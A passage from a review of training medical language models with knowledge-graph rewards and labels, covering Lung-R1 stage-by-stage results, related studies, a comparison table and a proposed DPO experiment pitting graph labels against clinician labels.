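The 14-billion-parameter version of Lung-R1 scored 4.36, the highest of 20 systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best system from outside the project, scored 4.21. But unlike the outside systems, Lung-R1 had trained on 3,569 other lung records with their diagnoses, and part of what it learned may be how doctors word such diagnoses.

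The results for each stage of training show that the graph reward had almost nothing to do with the diagnosis score:

| Stage | Multiple-choice questions | Written questions (0 to 5) | Diagnosis from records (0 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 63.2% | 3.996 | 3.7709 |
| After SFT | 67.2% | 4.298 | 4.3575 |
| After GRPO with the graph reward | 67.6% | 4.416 | 4.3583 |

GRPO raised the average diagnosis score by 0.0008, or about a quarter of a point across all 300 patients. On multiple-choice questions, it added one correct answer out of 250. The gain on written questions is larger, but half of the reward depended on matching the reference diagnosis. No run used only that half, so it is unclear whether the graph-based half helped.

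The graph may have been more useful during SFT, where it supplied 11,578 question-and-answer examples. Zeng and colleagues tested this with the 7-billion-parameter version. Its diagnosis score fell from 3.70 to 3.49 after training on the graph questions alone, but rose to 4.26 with hospital records alone and to 4.35 with both. The graph questions helped slightly when added to the hospital records but could not replace them.

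The graph also shaped the hospital examples. DeepSeek-R1, a general language model, wrote the reasoning for each record and had to stay within relations that the graph supported. The study did not include a version with unrestricted reasoning, so it did not test whether this constraint mattered.

MedCEG also uses GRPO with a graph-based reward. Mu and colleagues report that it outperformed existing medical reasoning methods. However, language models produced its reference graphs, so this result is little evidence for using a curated graph.

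### Explanations that clinicians preferred

In a 2025 study of disease prediction, clinicians compared explanations directly and preferred the graph-guided ones in 109 to 113 of 115 cases (94.8% to 98.3%).

However, the rival explanations came from a model that had not been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning alone can make explanations better organised and closer to the style that clinicians expect, whatever the source of the training examples. Clinicians liked the complete system, but to measure how much of that was due to the graph, the researchers would have needed a second model fine-tuned on the same number of explanations written without it.

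### The comparison that is missing

The table below compares these studies with the 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues, the only one that used DPO with graph labels.

| Study | Source of the labels or rewards | Training | Main comparison | Who or what judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jiang and colleagues | Graph extracted from medical text | DPO | Same system without graph feedback | Overlap with reference answers, and human evaluators |
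| Abdullah and colleagues | Graph merged from eight sources | ORPO, five rounds | ORPO on 5,000 human preferences | Physicians, the graph scorer and a rule checker |
| Yan and colleagues | Graph of diseases and symptoms | PPO | PPO with AI feedback | Recorded diagnoses |
| Kansal and Jha | Graph paths and an answer key | SFT, then GRPO | SFT only | Answer key from the same graph |
| Zeng and colleagues | Lung disease graph and recorded diagnoses | SFT, then GRPO | SFT only, and 18 outside systems | Automatic scores, checked against specialists' ratings |
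| Disease-prediction study, 2025 | Graph-guided explanations | Fine-tuning | Model without fine-tuning | Clinicians |

None of these studies trained the same model with DPO on the same number of pairs, once with graph labels and once with clinicians' labels. Abdullah and colleagues came closest, but they used ORPO, and their two sets of pairs differed in size and probably in subject, as well as in the source of their labels. MINT compared DPO with SFT and ORPO, but its preferences came from a trained classifier.

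The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A model would write two answers to each of 2,000 questions, and the graph and a group of clinicians would separately label each pair. Two copies of the model would then train with DPO under identical settings, one on each set of labels. Other clinicians would judge both models' answers to new questions without knowing which model had written them.

The questions and answers would be identical, so the two models could differ only because of labels on which the graph and the clinicians disagreed. If they agreed on 85% of pairs, the training sets would differ in 300 labels, and the models might be hard to tell apart. A third copy, trained to prefer the longer answer in every pair, would show whether the medical content of the labels mattered.

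One clinician would need about 67 hours to label 2,000 pairs at two minutes per pair. The final test would need more answers than the physicians in Abdullah and colleagues' study rated. If one model gave unsafe advice in 8% of its answers and the other in 5%, the researchers would need about 1,050 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A second version of the experiment could compare sets of pairs that cost the same, instead of sets of the same size. Once a graph has passed its audit, its labels cost very little, so a developer may be choosing between 2,000 pairs labelled by clinicians and 20,000 labelled by the graph. The larger set could produce the better model even if its labels were somewhat less accurate, provided the errors were scattered and did not come from a few false edges.
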